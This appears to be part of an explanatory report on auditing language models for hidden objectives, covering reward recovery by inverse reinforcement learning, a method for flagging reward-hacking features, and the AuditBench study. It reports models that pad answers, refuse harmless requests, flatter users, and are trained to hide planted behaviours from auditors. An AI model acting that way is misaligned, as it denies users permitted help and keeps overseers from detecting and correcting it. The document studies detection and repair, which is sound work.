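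The original model was also retrained on each recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's answers to the audited model's 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no detectable difference. Direct preference optimisation copied the audited model slightly better, but it does not produce a separate reward that an auditor can analyse.

Beigi and colleagues break the reward into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. The last step of their reward network is a weighted sum, so each feature contributes a specific amount to the score. They then compare a small set of known hacked responses with ordinary ones and flag any feature whose average contribution is positive on the hacked set and more than two standard deviations above normal.

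For a model that had learned to write long answers, this method flagged 22 features, including ones for restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. For an overcautious model, it flagged 19, including ones for stock refusals and hedging. Across three kinds of hacking, the total contribution of the flagged features ranked a hacked response above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward model's score. Simple rules such as counting words were right 79% of the time for length but did worse on the other two kinds.

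The flagged features can also help repair the model. Beigi and colleagues tried ignoring them in further training, penalising them, capping their total contribution, and fine-tuning on the model's own cleanest responses. Penalising them worked best overall. In the overcautious model, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. With the best existing method they tested, the model still refused 14.5% of harmless requests.

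IR3's diagnosis needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of reward hacking, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like. IR3 can then find the features behind it and measure how much they matter. It has not been shown to discover a kind of hacking that nobody suspected.

### From known objectives to unknown ones

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the objective first, then prompts that would reveal it. To study detoxification, for example, they used prompts likely to produce toxic text. Patel and colleagues note that the reward they recovered is specific to that task and may miss other preferences the model has learned. An auditor who does not know the objective cannot choose prompts this way.

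Comparing two models also requires access to the earlier one, which an outside auditor may not have, and the comparison leaves out whatever the two have in common. If a chatbot flattered its users as much before reinforcement learning as after it, the inferred reward will give flattery no weight.

An auditor can still run some of the tests without knowing the true reward. They can check whether the inferred reward identifies the trained model's output on new prompts, or retrain the earlier model and compare its behaviour with the audited model's. But these tests cover only the kinds of prompt the auditor thought to include.

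Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) show in *AuditBench* how much the choice of prompts can matter, although they did not test IRL. They built 56 models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to confess to them. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation, while others, such as opposition to AI regulation, might appear only when the subject came up. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

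The investigator identified models with a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts by chatting with them normally, but in only 37 when it also had transcripts from a standard set of test scenarios, many of them about sabotage. For models that deferred too much to users, the same transcripts raised its successes from 17 to 41.

Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. The best tool used a second model to generate many openings for the audited model to continue, and raised overall success from 35.5% to 58.0%. Success with this tool reached 87% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. The gains were modest on models that had learned from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had the stronger training against confession. In the IRL experiments,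 models acquired their objectives only through reinforcement learning on a known reward, and nothing was done to hide them.

Auditors can also ask a model to write both sides of a conversation. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, from Anthropic, reports that a model doing this sometimes reveals things as the user that it would not reveal as the assistant.

For now, IRL is better suited to finding a suspicious objective than to ruling one out. If an inferred reward favours padding, an auditor can ask the model for short answers and see whether the padding remains. If the reward contains nothing suspicious, the model may have no hidden objective, or it may have one that the prompts never triggered.
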